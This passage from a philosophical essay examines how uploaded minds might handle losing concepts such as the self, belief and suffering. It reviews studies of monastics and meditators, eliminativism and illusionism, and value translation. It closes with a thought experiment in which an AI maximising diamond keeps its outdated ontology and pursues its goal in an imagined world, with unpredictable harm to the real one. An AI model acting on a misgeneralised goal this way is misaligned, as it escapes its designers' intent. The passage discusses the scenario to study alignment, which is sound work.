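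Johnston was willing to let people extend their self-concern to both successors if they divided, as a sensible response to a strange situation that leaves ordinary life unchanged. This is quite persuasive for humans, who never divide, but uploads could divide every day. Even an upload that had never believed in a deep self would have to decide how many votes its copies get and which of them has to go to work.

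## What people feel and do after they stop believing in a lasting self

Some humans have already given up a concept that their values use. Buddhists deny that any self lasts through a life, and classical Buddhist philosophers such as Śāntideva thought that people who understood this would fear death less and care more about others. Parfit expected much the same of people who accepted reductionism about personal identity. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to test both predictions, with mixed and sometimes surprising results.

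### Tibetan monks and nuns

In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared five groups: monks and nuns in training at Tibetan monasteries in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, orthodox Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans who took part online. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

In the first task, 520 people rated how connected they were to the person they would be in a week, a year and five years, considering their personality, tastes, beliefs, values and ambitions. The scale ran from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). They also rated how much they agreed that they had a core self that never changes.

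A larger group of 1,585 people completed a 31-item scale on what would frighten them about dying a year from now. Four items concern self-annihilation, such as fear of "the loss and destruction of the self".

Finally, 1,181 people imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take one dose of medicine and live six months longer, or give it to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years.

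| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would never give up the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | – |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (nonreligious) |
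| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | – | 1.53 | 2.23 | – |

The monastics rejected the self more firmly than anyone else, but they were by far the most afraid of losing it. Most would have kept six months of life for themselves rather than give a stranger more than five years. Yet 95% said they coped with the thought of death by reflecting that no self stays the same.

Their extra fear was quite specific, since they scored about the same as most of the other groups on the death scale as a whole. They believed in an afterlife at least as much as the others did, so a lack of that belief can't explain the result.

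### Did they really believe it?

The monastics may well have been reciting doctrine. Every one of them gave a connectedness of zero for five years ahead, which is hard to take as a forecast because the question asked about values and ambitions, and people training for a religious life presumably expected to keep a few of those.

However, some evidence suggests that philosophical training changed how the monastics thought about essences in general, not just what they said about selves. *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, Nichols and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of the same research, describes a task in which scientists make a horse look just like a deer, or turn a tie into shoelaces. Americans and Hindus were much more likely to say that the horse was still a horse than that the tie was still a tie. The monastics treated the two cases more alike,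 while lay Tibetans answered like the Americans and Hindus.

The researchers take their explanation from the Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa, who distinguished two kinds of self-grasping. Philosophical self-grasping is a conviction, learned from a religion or a theory, that the self is real, and good arguments can remove it. Innate self-grasping is the sense of being someone who continues over time. People have it without any theory, and Tsongkhapa thought only prolonged meditation could remove it. On this account, the monastics had lost their philosophical self-grasping but still had the innate kind.

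Nichols and colleagues suggest that memory sustains the innate sense of self. However much you have changed since your first kiss, it still seems to have happened to you. They point out that Tibetan autobiographies, written by people of high spiritual standing, describe memories in much the same way. When the narrator of *The Life of Milarepa* recalls finding a heap of rags and bones and realising that the bones were his mother's, he remembers the grief as his own, not as that of some earlier bundle of mental states.

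But if everybody has innate self-grasping, it can't alone explain why the monastics were much more frightened of death than other people. Perhaps the doctrine removes the idea that a self passes from one life to the next but leaves the sense of self within this life untouched. Death would then end the only self the monastics had any feeling for, whereas Hindus and Christians can expect their souls to carry on. Garfield and colleagues conclude that "a little Buddhism may be worse than none at all".

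This explanation is ingenious, but it doesn't fit the nonreligious Americans very well. Many of them presumably also expect death to be the end of them, yet they scored only 3.33.

This explanation is also hard to refute, because any frightened Buddhist can be counted as still grasping at a self. The claim that calm physics students have only patched their model has the same problem. Testing the explanation would require people who have done the meditation, and none of the people in these studies were long-term meditators.

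Another possible explanation is that monasteries encourage the fear of death. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnography of Tibetan Buddhist practice, describes people who fear death because they understand it intimately, and who use that fear to fight desire and attachment. However, the scholars thought a good Buddhist would have very little of this fear, and lay Tibetans, who share much of the culture, didn't have it either.

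Another possible explanation is that some monastics misread the scale. It ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the scores afterwards. If the monastics had read it backwards, their true average would be 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. But bilingual assistants checked the translations, and the monastics also appeared unusually keen to stay alive when they answered the medicine question, which used a different format. Those answers are hard to interpret too, because the dose was imaginary and the monastics may have thought their lives would do more good than a random stranger's, or may just have answered more honestly.

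Nobody seems to have repeated the study directly, and it covers a single Buddhist tradition. The difference is too large to dismiss easily, but it would be unwise to rely much on the exact numbers.

### Giving by people who expect to change

Five years earlier, the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who also worked on the study of the monastics, had helped find nearly the opposite. Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013), in *Selfless giving*, told 125 adults that they had a one-in-four chance of winning $6 and asked how much they would give to Save the Children. Some would get the money in a week and others in a year. People who expected to change more over the year gave more, but only when the money was a year away, and the correlation was modest (*r* = −0.26).

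This correlation could have many causes, so in a second study the researchers tried to change the belief. Some of the 155 participants read that people's characters change a great deal over time, and others read that they stay much the same. Those who read about change gave more of the money due in a year, but no more of the money due in a week. A third study, with 140 students, had the same result.

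In the third study, the students also chose 32 times between a smaller sum tomorrow and a larger sum in a year. Those who had read about change waited for the larger sum 18 times on average, and the others nearly 22 times. The students who had read about change were more willing to give money away because they cared less about the person who would be spending it next year, not simply because they had become less selfish. An upload that felt distant from its successors might likewise give away their savings, and might be just as careless about leaving them in debt.

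In the last study, 68 people divided an imaginary $155 between a friend now and themselves at a later date. They tended to give more when they felt closer to the friend than to their future self, though the link was weak for any one person. But *Future-oriented generosity* (2019) reports that thinking about the future sometimes makes people generous, perhaps because they want a good reputation later. Someone who stopped identifying with their future self might lose that motive.

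If weak connectedness makes people generous, the monastics, at 6.1 out of 100, should have been the most generous. The stakes may explain some of the difference, since giving up a few dollars is easier than giving up half a year of life. What the two groups had learned also differed. The students read that *they* would be different in a year. This was news about a self they already cared about, so their concern for themselves could adjust to it as it would to any other news. The monastics had learned that there was no self. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the idea that values can adjust to new facts about their objects much more easily than to the loss of those objects.

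### Meditators and ayahuasca users

Some evidence about people with longer training comes from a laboratory at the University of Haifa. Its researchers record the brain's magnetic fields while a person looks at photographs of their own face or a stranger's, shown under a word that is either related to death or merely unpleasant. After several identical photographs, the person sees a blend of the two faces. The brain normally reacts to the change about a quarter of a second later.

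In 24 people from the general population, this reaction appeared when a stranger's face was shown with either a death word or an unpleasant word, and when the person's own face was shown with an unpleasant word. It disappeared when the person's own face was shown with a death word. The researchers interpret this as denial. They think the brain treats death as something that happens to other people, and protects its model of the self from evidence to the contrary.

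In *Training the embodied self in its impermanence*, Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 38 meditators, predicting that they would be less defensive. The meditators' brains did react to their own faces when shown with death words, which the researchers took as a sign of acceptance. *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation* appears to describe the larger group they came from. The 46 people in that group had practised for between 115 and nearly 25,000 hours, and had just taken a three-week course in loosening the boundaries of the self.

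*Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* (Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana, 2025) tested 50 people who had drunk ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from the Amazon, at an average of 58 ceremonies. On average, they rated their most intense experience of losing the self at 83 out of 100. The researchers expected them to resemble the meditators, but their brains showed the same pattern as the general population's. The difference from the meditators was moderate (*d* = 0.54, about half a standard deviation).

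Yet the ayahuasca users said they were much less afraid of death than the general population (*d* = 1.16), and even a little less afraid than the meditators (*d* = 0.44). Their reported fear had changed, but a faster, less conscious response had not. The researchers suggest that intense experiences aren't enough and that meditators change because they train their attention for years. This is only a hypothesis, but the comparison counts against the idea that a vivid experience of selflessness is enough by itself.

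Philosophy did not reduce the fear of death in the monasteries, and the evidence doesn't show that meditation does. Among the ayahuasca users, the brain marker had no clear relation to fear of death, measured by either questionnaire or reaction time, so losing the marker may not mean losing the fear. *Understanding the brain mechanisms of death-denial for fostering mindfulness-based existential resilience*, a report on the meditation project, adds that the same defences also broke down in people who had never meditated, which the researchers attributed to the prolonged terror of the Covid pandemic. People who lose these defences may have accepted death, or may just be overwhelmed.

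The groups also weren't tested side by side, and people weren't randomly assigned to years of meditation, so those who found it frightening may have given up early. Calm meditators may also still expect to survive death. The typical meditator in the Haifa study was 80% certain that consciousness continues after death, and the typical ayahuasca user was 90% certain. In *Advanced Meditators’ meaning, sense, and emotions related to the end of life*, based on interviews with 45 experienced practitioners, the most common view (40%) was that consciousness outlasts the body. These beliefs can't explain why the two Haifa groups differed, though.

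The only randomised evidence comes from much shorter training. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of brief mindfulness exercises. David, Berkovich-Ohana and Dor-Ziderman (2025), who cite the trial in *Embracing change*, say that mindfulness training lowers self-reported fear of death. But people can do a breathing exercise and still believe in a self, so this is weak evidence about the effects of losing the concept. The same is true of *Death anxiety as mediator of relationship between renunciation of desire*, which links lower death anxiety to giving up desires.

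### Losing the self well or badly

Whether people like losing the sense of self may matter more than how completely they lose it. In the Haifa meditation project, signs of death acceptance were associated with how pleasant the meditators found the dissolving of the self, not with how deep it was.

Losing belief in a lasting self isn't always pleasant. In *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here*, Lindahl and Britton (2019) identified six changes in the sense of self among Buddhist meditators who had run into difficulties. These included losing the feeling of being the one who acts, losing the sense that one's experiences are one's own, and feeling the boundary between oneself and the world shift. *A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* asked meditators about episodes in which they or the world had seemed unreal. Of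 the 52 who gave their hours of practice, 22 had their first episode within 100 hours. More practice, before the first episode or over a lifetime, didn't make the experience reliably better or worse.

"Losing the self" covers several things, and a person could lose one and keep the others. An upload that no longer felt like the author of its actions might still dread deletion, or it might lose the dread and still keep its promises.

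These findings suggest that people can sincerely change what they say about the self while their feelings stay attached to the old concept. Long training may change those feelings, or at least some of the brain responses connected with them. An upload that has just accepted an argument against the self should therefore not count on being calm if the operator comes to delete it the next day.

*Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* uses the monastics to separate two questions about Parfit's view: whether a more selfless attitude to death would be rational, and whether it would console anyone. The upload could have a good answer to the first question and still be terrified, so its fear wouldn't show that the argument was wrong.

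The monastics are also an imperfect guide to enhanced uploads, because they had probably only revised their everyday model of the self. They still thought of themselves as continuing persons when they planned their days, remembered their childhoods and chose who got the medicine. Perhaps nobody has ever been in the position of an upload whose working model of itself contained no lasting person. Such an upload might also be able to edit the fear directly instead of meditating for years, and none of these studies tests that.

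## Folk psychology: values built on belief, desire and suffering

The Tibetan monastics had given up the idea of a self, at least in what they said, but they still thought of themselves and each other as people who believe, want, fear and suffer. These are the terms of folk psychology, the everyday account of minds, and most of what people value in one another depends on them. Nobody can respect a friend's wishes unless the friend has wishes, and a false statement is a lie only if the speaker doesn't believe it. Doubting folk psychology would therefore threaten more of an upload's values than doubting only the self.

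### A theory that could be false

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argued that folk psychology is a theory, because people use it to explain and predict what others do, and that takes general laws, even if rough ones. One such law is that anyone who hopes that *p*, and then discovers that *p*, is pleased. Another is that if someone wants *p*, believes that *q* would bring *p* about, and is able to do *q*, then they will do *q*, unless they have conflicting desires or a better plan. Most people don't think of folk psychology as a theory, and would say they know they have beliefs in the same way that they know they have a headache.

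Churchland pointed out that these laws closely resemble those of physics. "Has a mass of 5 kilograms" relates a thing to a number, and physical laws use arithmetic to get from one number to another. Similarly, "believes that Tom is tall" relates a person to a proposition, and folk psychology uses logic to get from one proposition to another. Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears propositional attitudes because they relate people to propositions.

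If this is right, introspection doesn't protect folk psychology from error. Someone who introspects and finds a belief is applying a theory out of habit, and could be as wrong as the people who saw the sphere of the stars turning.

The next premises are about the theory's record. Folk psychology explains very little about sleep, mental illness, creativity, memory, or how anyone catches a ball on the run. Nor can it explain how infants and animals learn, because it treats learning as storing and manipulating propositions, which is itself a skill that a child has to learn. The theory's scope has also shrunk. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but they now apply the theory literally only to humans and other higher animals, and even there they use it hardly any better than Sophocles did. Finally, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together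 into one account of human beings that has no place for beliefs and desires.

Churchland concluded only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination. Eliminative materialism is the bolder thesis that folk psychology is so defective that neuroscience will eventually replace it instead of showing what beliefs and desires are made of. William Lycan notes that nobody accepts this thesis about beliefs and desires without qualification, and that its supporters treat it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

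The premises about folk psychology's record aren't equally strong. It may never have been a theory of sleep or of catching balls, in which case its failure to explain them doesn't count against it. Its lack of progress would matter less if it had been roughly right about ordinary action from the start. Its isolation from the other sciences is more worrying, but Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares beliefs with tables and chairs, which exist even though physics doesn't use those categories.

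It is also unclear which theory is in question. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, argue that the name can mean either a theory that people's brains use to predict what others will do, or the commonplaces about minds that most people would accept. An upload that looked for the first in its own workings might not find it, because people may predict others largely by imagining themselves in their place.

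### Looking for a belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that folk psychology treats each belief as a separate item that has a particular content and can cause things without help from a person's other beliefs. They called this propositional modularity. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. They argued that discovering that the mind lacks this modularity would count against the existence of beliefs.

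In another of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would be enough to show that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about which belief Clouseau used.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small artificial neural network to classify sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. A learning procedure adjusted the connection strengths until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified "Cats have legs", which was not among the sixteen.

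But no part of the network stood for the statement that dogs have fur. Each answer used many connections, which were also used for many other answers. The researchers trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, so nobody could identify one part of the second network as the belief that fish have eggs.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. They took no position on whether it does. They also conceded that such a network might store each statement separately in some hidden code, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument.

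Some critics doubted that a network of this kind could learn even a few thousand statements. Large language models, which also spread information over many connections, have since proved them wrong. But these models have made a hidden code seem more likely too, because researchers can sometimes change a model's answers about one fact while leaving most of its other answers unchanged, though these edits often have side effects.

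An enhanced upload could search its own memory for its belief that the server's operator keeps promises. If folk psychology is right, it may find a state that it can delete without forgetting anything else. If its memory is more like the little network, any edit that removes the belief will also change other things, such as its opinion of an old teacher and its memory of a tune. The upload will then have found only a tendency, spread across its whole memory, to say and do certain things when the operator comes up, instead of a belief.

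The upload could decide to call that tendency the belief. Ramsey and colleagues thought this would not save folk psychology, because such tendencies can't act separately. If Clouseau's memory were distributed, the same connections would dispose him to say that the hotel is closed and that the train has stopped running. It would make no sense to ask which of the two beliefs led him to suspect the butler.

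A desire might also turn out to be several separate processes. We expect one state to make us pursue a thing, to make us enjoy getting it, and to be what we report when we say we want it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food, yet still respond to sweet tastes with the facial movements that normally go with pleasure. An upload might similarly find that one process makes it check its messages, another makes reading them pleasant, and a third produces the explanation that it wanted to hear from its friends. Its concept of desire would then be split rather than eliminated, and the upload would have to decide which of these processes its friends should care about when they try to give it what it wants.

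### Preferences, consent, autonomy, responsibility and honesty

Churchland thought that if folk psychology failed, people would still care about norms, and neuroscience would give them a better level of understanding at which to restate them. How much of a value could survive this restatement depends on how far it concerns what people do rather than what goes on in their minds.

Many people think that things go well for someone when their preferences are satisfied. Ramsey and colleagues imagined Alice, who wants to send some e-mails and talk to her research assistant, and can do both at her office. Perhaps only the wish to talk made her go. If the assistant is away, whether she got what she came for depends on which desire made her go. If people turned out not to have separate desires like these, we could still observe Alice's choices and try to give her more of what she chooses. But people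 choose differently when the options are worded differently. We usually deal with this by asking what they really want, and without separate desires that question might no longer have an answer.

Consent raises a similar difficulty about beliefs. Suppose the operator asks an upload to agree to a new memory system, saying truthfully that it is faster and falsely that a hundred other uploads have tested it safely. We might let the upload's consent stand if it agreed only because of the speed, but not if it agreed because of the tests. If the upload's beliefs are stored in a distributed way, there may be no fact about which claim persuaded it.

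Stephen Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) discusses a way round this from the philosopher Andy Clark, who proposed that a belief causes an action if the agent would not have acted without it, even if the belief isn't a separate part of anything. An upload could almost run the experiment by restoring a backup from before the conversation and leaving out the lie. If the restored copy refused, the lie presumably mattered. Stich objects that this test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough. If Clouseau had not known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel, but he could still have been thinking of the train. A rule that cancels any agreement given after false information would avoid the problem, but it would also cancel some perfectly good agreements.

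Autonomy usually means acting on one's own desires, and on some accounts one must also want to have those desires. It also requires a difference between persuasion and manipulation. We think of persuasion as giving people reasons, which are beliefs that support other beliefs. If the upload has no states whose contents can support one another, a good argument and a secret edit are just two ways of changing its connections. The upload might still distinguish changes that go through its normal process for weighing evidence from changes that bypass it. This would preserve much of the distinction, but it wouldn't explain why the normal process deserves respect, since the upload could have redesigned that too.

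Responsibility depends on what people knew. If one upload erases a disk holding the only copy of another, it matters a great deal whether it knew what was on the disk. A court that no longer used the concepts of knowledge and intention could still ask what the upload would have done if the disk had been labelled, and whether punishing it would make others more careful. The verdicts might often be the same. But an upload that erased the disk unknowingly would go free because punishing it would be useless, rather than because it was innocent.

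Honesty might change the most. Churchland imagined a future science in which a person's real cognitive states are "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, and a sentence the person sincerely asserts is a one-dimensional projection of such a state, like a shadow. Nobody could then say exactly what they thought, and an honest person could at best choose the sentence that misled others least.

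He also imagined people connecting their brains directly, as a thick cable of nerve fibres connects the two halves of one brain. He put the capacity of that cable at more than 200 million bits per second, compared with less than 500 for spoken English, and thought that people connected this way might stop talking altogether. Uploads could presumably build such a connection more easily than humans could. Among them, being honest might mean keeping the connection open. Someone who values honesty because it lets people rely on each other might welcome this, but someone who admires a friend for admitting an awkward truth would lose what they admire.

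### Suffering

Doubts about belief may not extend to suffering. A newborn can be in pain without having an attitude to any proposition, and a person in agony doesn't seem to be applying a theory. Illusionism about consciousness raises a separate doubt about suffering.

Many philosophers distinguish a pain's effects on a person's body, thoughts and behaviour from how it feels. They think that only that person can know how it feels, and that no description of the effects captures it. They call such feels phenomenal properties, and illusionists deny that these exist. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Keith Frankish (2024) says that the brain may track its own complicated reactions by making a simplified model of them, which leads people to think that they are aware of simple inner qualities. He compares the model to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful but don't show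 what is happening inside the machine.

The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that if illusionism is true, nobody has ever suffered. Frankish replies that illusionists reject a theory about pain, not pain itself. Similarly, Hippocrates wasn't denying that people had seizures when he said epilepsy was not a divine affliction.

François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, argued in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* (2019) that this doesn't remove the difficulty. Most people think that pain is bad because of how it feels. In his example, a man called Piotr wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it has had no lasting effect on him. Piotr's hour is clearly bad, and it seems bad because of how it feels. Kammerer then describes a second Piotr, who is physically identical but has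 no phenomenal properties. This Piotr also judges that everything is awful and wants it to stop. If illusionism is true, every real person in pain is like the second Piotr.

Kammerer gives illusionists three options. They can say that only phenomenal feelings could ever matter, in which case nothing matters. They can say that such feelings would matter if they existed, but that other things matter too. In that case, real pain is probably less bad than people think, because it would take an "amazing coincidence" for the other things to make up exactly for the missing badness. Or they can deny that phenomenal feelings would make anything bad, but then they must find something else that makes pain bad.

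Kammerer thinks the most promising candidate for what makes pain bad is that people in pain dislike it and want it to stop, but he has doubts about this too. He imagines Andrei, whose brain and behaviour are exactly like Piotr's but who feels bliss. If an unfelt desire for relief made pain bad, Andrei's night would be as bad as Piotr's, which is very hard to believe. It would also be hard to explain why conscious pain matters so much more than any unconscious pain under anaesthetic, since both may involve a frustrated desire. An upload that could inspect all its own processes might find a great many frustrated desires it had never been aware of.

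Frankish's main reply is that we imagine the two cases differently. We picture the first Piotr by remembering a terrible pain of our own and adding the theory that it had a phenomenal feel. We picture the second by thinking of a sketchy diagram of brain functions, so the first seems worse. But if illusionism is true, the pain we remembered was itself a set of brain functions. The two Piotrs are then in the same state, and it is no coincidence that their pains are equally bad.

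He also considers a pain that has only its phenomenal feel. Piotr would not be tense, frightened or distracted. He would not want relief, or even believe he was in pain. It is hard to see this as worse than having all of those reactions without the feel. Frankish thinks pain is bad because of the reactions: it seizes our attention, disrupts our thoughts, and makes us desperate for it to stop.

This is a good reply to the worry that illusionists should care less about pain. It also answers the case of Andrei at least partly, since we may not be able to imagine a man who feels bliss but has every reaction of a man in agony. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish had already suggested that people may hold on to the idea of phenomenal feelings because they fear losing their sympathy for those who suffer. But it is still unclear how we know that pain is bad. Kammerer asks why people should trust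 introspection about the badness of their pains if it misleads them about the nature of those pains. James Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, similarly objects that combining illusionism with physicalism leaves our judgements about consciousness without any rational basis.

The problem also affects people who don't call themselves illusionists. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, a reply to the philosopher Leonard Dung, Kammerer (2024) argues that every plausible physicalist theory of consciousness has to admit some degree of illusion.

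Humans apparently can't shake off the illusion that their pains have an inner quality, even when they reject it in theory, but an upload could remove the process that produces it. On Frankish's view, the upload would still suffer much as before, because the illusion isn't what makes pain bad. To suffer less, it would have to change its reactions to pain, which it could do one at a time. It might keep the urge to protect a damaged part of itself but remove the fear and the trouble concentrating. Someone would then have to judge how much of the suffering was left.

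Frankish accepts that there will be no sharp answer. He thinks we should ask which sensitivities and reactions a creature has, and how we ought to care about it given those, instead of asking whether it is conscious. That is sensible advice about insects and an upload's half-finished copies, but, as Frankish admits, it leaves open how much weight to give each reaction.

The doubts about suffering and about belief also make each other worse. Illusionists explain why pain is bad by citing fear, anxiety and the desire for relief, all folk-psychological terms. Frankish uses these terms to refer to whatever the brain is doing, which will still be there whatever it is called. Under a default rule of valuing whatever the old object turns out to be made of, the upload would then go on caring about the mechanism of pain. But that mechanism has many parts, and the upload had used the word "desire"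 to pick out the ones that mattered.

### In defence of beliefs and desires

One traditional defence of folk psychology is that "belief" names a role and not a kind of stuff. A belief is whatever perception tends to cause and whatever combines with desires to cause action, so finding only neurons in the brain wouldn't show that there are no beliefs. Churchland replied that alchemy could have been defended in the same way. Alchemists thought that a spirit called "mercury" made metals shiny and able to melt. When chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have said that "having the spirit of mercury" was just the role of being shiny and melting when heated, and that alchemy was basically sound. If this defence could have saved alchemy, it can't be enough to save folk psychology. Folk psychology's defenders need to show that beliefs and desires really help explain what people do.

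In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor argued that everyday psychology works so well that people hardly notice it. In his example, a stranger phones from another state to invite him to give a lecture on Tuesday, and Fodor agrees and says which flight he will take. From those few words, the stranger can predict where Fodor will be several days later, which no neuroscientist could have done by examining his brain. Alchemy had no comparable success. But Fodor's argument is strongest when there is no better theory. An enhanced upload might have one, and might find that it can predict more, and more reliably, with its new model than with "Fodor wants to give the lecture".

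Daniel Dennett's defence of belief and desire can survive a better theory. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item, even if the description gets a few items wrong. His main example is the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which each square of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. Some shapes, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. The rules don't mention gliders, but anyone who can see them can predict what the grid will do with far less work. Dennett thought beliefs and desires are patterns in people's behaviour that are real in the same way.

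He had earlier imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they didn't see that the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, by telephone or in writing, they would miss something real about the stock market. By the same reasoning, an enhanced upload that stopped noticing what its friends wanted would have lost some knowledge, however good its new model was.

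Dennett's view also greatly weakens the argument from distributed storage, because a pattern in behaviour doesn't need a separate item in memory. Stich agrees that if beliefs are only patterns of this kind, no discovery about people's inner mechanisms could show that they lack beliefs, as long as they behave in the right way. But the view has two drawbacks for an upload. Dennett accepted that two different sets of beliefs might fit someone's behaviour equally well, with no fact about which was correct, so there may be no fact about why the upload agreed to the new memory system. The pattern also exists only while the behaviour fits it, and an upload that kept editing itself might eventually stop behaving like something with beliefs and desires.

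Lynne Rudder Baker objected in *Saving Belief* (1987) that eliminativism undercuts itself, which she called cognitive suicide. Asserting something normally expresses a belief, and accepting a theory on the evidence means believing it for reasons. If there are no beliefs, then nobody has ever accepted eliminativism or had a reason to.

Paul Churchland had already replied to an argument of this kind with a parallel from Patricia Churchland. A seventeenth-century thinker denies the existence of vital spirit, the substance that supposedly makes bodies alive. A critic answers that without vital spirit the thinker would be dead, and his words would mean nothing. The critic has assumed the theory under dispute, and so has anyone who says that words can have meaning only if they express beliefs.

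The parallel shows that Baker's argument can't prove that beliefs exist, but the two cases aren't exactly alike. Someone who doubted vital spirit could agree that they were alive, and point to breathing and growth while they waited for a better explanation. Eliminativists can't yet describe what they are doing when they propose their theory, except by saying that they believe it and want others to believe it too.

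Stich, once a leading supporter of eliminativism, came to think there was something wrong with the question of whether beliefs exist. Even if most folk-psychological claims about beliefs are false, beliefs may still exist, and people may simply have been wrong about them, as Ptolemy was wrong about the planets. To infer that beliefs don't exist because the theory is false, one needs an account of what makes a word refer to something.

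On one account, a term in a theory refers to whatever fits almost everything the theory says about it. "Belief" might then refer to nothing, but so might nearly every scientific term, because most theories contain mistakes. On another account, a term refers to whatever began the chain of causes that led to its present use, however badly people have described it since. Lycan takes this view, and expects "belief" to turn out to refer to some inner state that carries information but has few of the properties common sense gives it. Stich complained that this view makes it almost impossible to conclude that beliefs don't exist, because we might as well say that phlogiston, which chemists once thought escaped from burning things, was oxygen.

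In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues hoped for an account of reference somewhere between the two. A year later, Stich doubted that any account was correct for such cases. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions. When people are asked to imagine that a theory is wrong about one thing after another, they tend to stop having clear intuitions. If so, "Are there beliefs?" has no determinate answer in the very situation where eliminativists want to answer "no". Stich added that an answer wouldn't be very interesting anyway, because there are many possible ways of pairing words with things, and ours is special only in that it happens to fit our intuitions. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he maintained that even if the sciences develop just as eliminativists expect, no argument for elimination works.

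This is a convincing account of why the debate has lasted so long. It would be odd if a friend's consent stopped mattering because of a fact about how the word "belief" got its reference, so an upload would do better to ask which features of the old states were important to it and whether anything still has them. Serdal Tümkaya's *Method Before Ontology* (2026) argues that eliminativism was always mainly a method for revising, replacing or retiring psychological concepts under pressure from science, and only secondarily a list of things that don't exist. An upload could treat its own concepts the same way.

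### When "value" is one of the concepts in doubt

However, to ask what was important to it, the upload has to use folk psychology. To value something is, roughly, to want it and to approve of wanting it. To endorse a translation is to judge that it keeps what one cared about. Even an ontological crisis is defined by what an agent believes, and value drift by what its earlier self would have endorsed. If no mental states correspond to these words, the upload can't say whether it is in a crisis or whether its values have drifted.

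The crisis over personal identity was easier in this respect. An upload that had stopped believing in a single continuing self had lost something its values were about, but it could still consult those values by asking what it wanted to happen to its copies.

Dai's change-collecting robot also had an easier problem, because its designers had written down its utility function *U* and it lacked only the translation *f*. A human upload has no such record, and its new model of the mind redescribes its values, perhaps as tendencies spread over its whole memory. It has to work out what *U* was before it can look for *f*, and people do that by asking what someone wants.

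The upload could use the old concepts until it has better ones. Churchland used ordinary sentences to argue that sentences reveal only a narrow part of what goes on in a mind, and there was nothing wrong with using a flawed tool to repair itself. Dennett's patterns would also help, because if "endorse" picks out a real pattern in how the upload behaves, it can be rather vague and still rule out the worst translations. This is probably enough for an upload that has changed only a little.

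It is less likely to be enough for an upload whose behaviour no longer fits the human pattern well. Such an upload might find that two processes each do part of what endorsing used to do. One produces a plan after long calculation, and the other sets off a sort of alarm when the upload considers certain changes to itself. Suppose the upload is thinking of deleting its grief for a dead friend, and the calculation favours deletion but the alarm goes off. A human in this position would ask which of the two reflected what they really valued, but the upload has only these two processes with which to answer that question.

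## Computing a translation from the old world model to the new one

Suppose an upload has recovered what its old self valued, perhaps by restoring a backup and asking it many questions, and has written this down as a utility function *U* over the states of its old model. The upload still needs to translate *U* into its new model. A few researchers have looked for general ways to do this, mostly for artificial agents, but the mathematics is the same for an upload.

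### Why an agent can't just keep its old ontology

A thought experiment about an agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond suggests that the simplest policy, never giving up the old ontology, would go badly.

Few things worth wanting are easier to define than diamond, which consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the agent's designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so the agent can only consider hypotheses in which atoms are the smallest things. Its model represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, and *U* counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others.

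The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. None of its hypotheses include protons, but it could still explain the results by supposing that the world contains an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the simulated pictures to the agent's camera. This may be the simplest explanation the agent can express, even though it sounds absurd to us. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contains the computer, and it is hard to guess what it would do to the real world in the process.

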